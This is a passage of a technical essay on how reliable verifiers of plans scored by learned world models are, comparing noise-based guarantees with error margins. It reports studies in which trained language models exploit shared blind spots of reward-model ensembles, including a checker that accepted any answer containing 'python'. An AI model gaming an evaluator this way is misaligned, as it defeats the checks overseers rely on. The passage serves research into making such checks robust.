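Combining the models' answers dilutes an error that only one model makes, such as one caused by a team's mistake or an unlucky training run, and the noise hides what remains. An error that all 100 models share is not diluted, and it is 30 times the scale of the noise. The guarantee doesn't cover this error because it is about replacing one model, and the other 99 would still contain the error.

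The streaming argument fails for world models at its third step. A fixed stream misleads each copy of the algorithm with probability at most 1/10 because the designers drew the random bits themselves, from a distribution they know. World models are not drawn this way. If every team omits rain, the chance that a model overrates a wet-road plan is 100 percent, even before anyone asks a question.

Research on automated judges suggests that shared errors are common. A reward model predicts how people would rate an answer, and developers use it to train language models. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that several reward models together resisted exploitation better than one did, especially when they had been pretrained separately and not just tuned separately at the end. But training still produced answers that exploited the whole group wherever its members had similar error patterns.

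*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) separates the errors of an ensemble's judges into a part specific to each judge, which makes them disagree, and a part common to all. The common part shifts the judges' average without making them disagree, so a search can exploit it and measuring disagreement won't reveal it.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a measurement in which nine leading AI judges provided only about two effective votes. In a simple model where every pair of judges has errors with correlation ρ, n judges are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Nine judges are equivalent to two if ρ is about 0.44, and at that correlation 100 judges would be equivalent to 2.3. Real correlations surely vary between pairs, but adding similar judges evidently helps little.

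The survey also suggests that the two kinds of error behave differently once something optimizes against them. In one study, a language model learned mathematics from a checker whose verdicts were reversed on 40 percent of the questions. It still reached 72.0 percent on a standard test, against 75.9 percent with a correct checker. In another study, on arithmetic tasks, the checker consistently accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the share of correct answers fell from 85.6 to 0.6 percent. A private average over many judges removes the first kind of error, which did little damage even without averaging.

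The formal guarantee also requires many copies, at least (1/ε²)·ln(2ε/δ) in the transfer theorem that Hassidim and colleagues use. With that many, the share of misled copies exceeds its expected value by more than 10ε with probability at most δ/ε. Keeping the excess below 30 percentage points with 99 percent confidence requires a total ε of 0.03 over all queries, and so about 5,900 copies. Sharper versions of the theorem would lower the figure. But an extra copy of a streaming algorithm takes only a little memory, whereas building an extra world model with independent errors takes separate developers, data and assumptions.

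### The five relations compared

| Neighbours | Are M's errors hard to learn? | Can a verifier use the answers? | What the guarantee is relative to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets that differ in one record | Only errors that come from a few records | Yes | A model with the same bias |
| Models that differ in one transition | Yes, up to the size the designer allows for | Only if that size is tiny | A model with one other transition |
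| All models, with protection that fades with distance | Only errors smaller than the noise, and for few queries | Yes, if the noise is small | Models with nearly the same scores |
| M and its corrected version | Yes, for the named error | Not for plans the error affects | The corrected model, which somebody has to specify |
| Collections that differ in one model | Yes for one model's own errors, no for shared ones | Yes, with many models | A collection with the same shared errors |

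### A bound on the error that needs no secrecy

Several of these relations need a bound b on how far M's score for a plan can be from the right one, because the noise has to be scaled to b. If the designer knows that |e(q)| ≤ b for every plan q, the noise is unnecessary. The verifier can raise its threshold from t to t + b, and every plan it accepts will then be truly worth at least t. This holds however long the optimizer searches, even if it knows M, b and every error in detail.

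Such a bound also limits the loss from choosing the plan with the highest score. Let q* be the plan that is really best and q̂ the plan that M scores highest. Then

f_W(q*) − f_W(q̂) = [f_W(q*) − f_M(q*)] + [f_M(q*) − f_M(q̂)] + [f_M(q̂) − f_W(q̂)] ≤ b + 0 + b.

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because q̂ has the highest score in M. Lobel and Parr derive the bound of 2b on the loss this way, and *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) uses the same three brackets for policies tuned in an inaccurate simulator. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) obtains the same bound for systems that simulate each candidate and then evaluate the result. For these systems, b is the number of steps times the error per step, capped at 1, plus the error of the evaluation. A model that predicts a plan's value directly, without simulating the steps, has the same guarantee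 if its predictions are within b of the true value for every candidate.

A margin is much smaller than the noise needed to hide errors of the same size. Suppose b = 0.005 and an optimizer asks 100 questions. Hiding errors of that size in all 100 answers, with ε just under 1 and δ = 0.00001, takes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.24. The margin stays at 0.005 however many questions the optimizer asks.

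Streaming algorithms offer a parallel. Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* that deterministic algorithms resist adaptive adversaries because they are correct on every possible input. But they need more memory. To count distinct items approximately, a deterministic algorithm needs memory proportional to the number of possible items, while a randomized one needs roughly the logarithm of that number.

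For world models, this requires knowledge of W. The simulation lemma guarantees b ≤ 0.005 for a 100-step plan only if M misplaces at most 0.00005 of the probability at each step, in every state the plan could reach. Ordinary tests measure the average error over the situations in the data, not the largest error anywhere. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma that uses average error. This version adds a term for how far the plan's behaviour departs from the behaviour that produced the data, so the bound is tight only for plans that resemble past ones. It also compares M only with the environment that the data came from, so it doesn't cover a change such as rain.

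The braking example shows how a bound can fail. Suppose the engineers allow for errors of up to 60 metres. At 30 metres per second, M predicts 69 metres to spare, so the verifier approves the plan. It is right to do so, because the car stops on the wet road with 10 metres left. At 32 metres per second, M predicts about 67 metres to spare and the verifier approves again, but M's error has grown to nearly 70 metres and the car runs off the end of the road. The engineers could not have learned from any number of stops on a dry road that 60 metres was too low.
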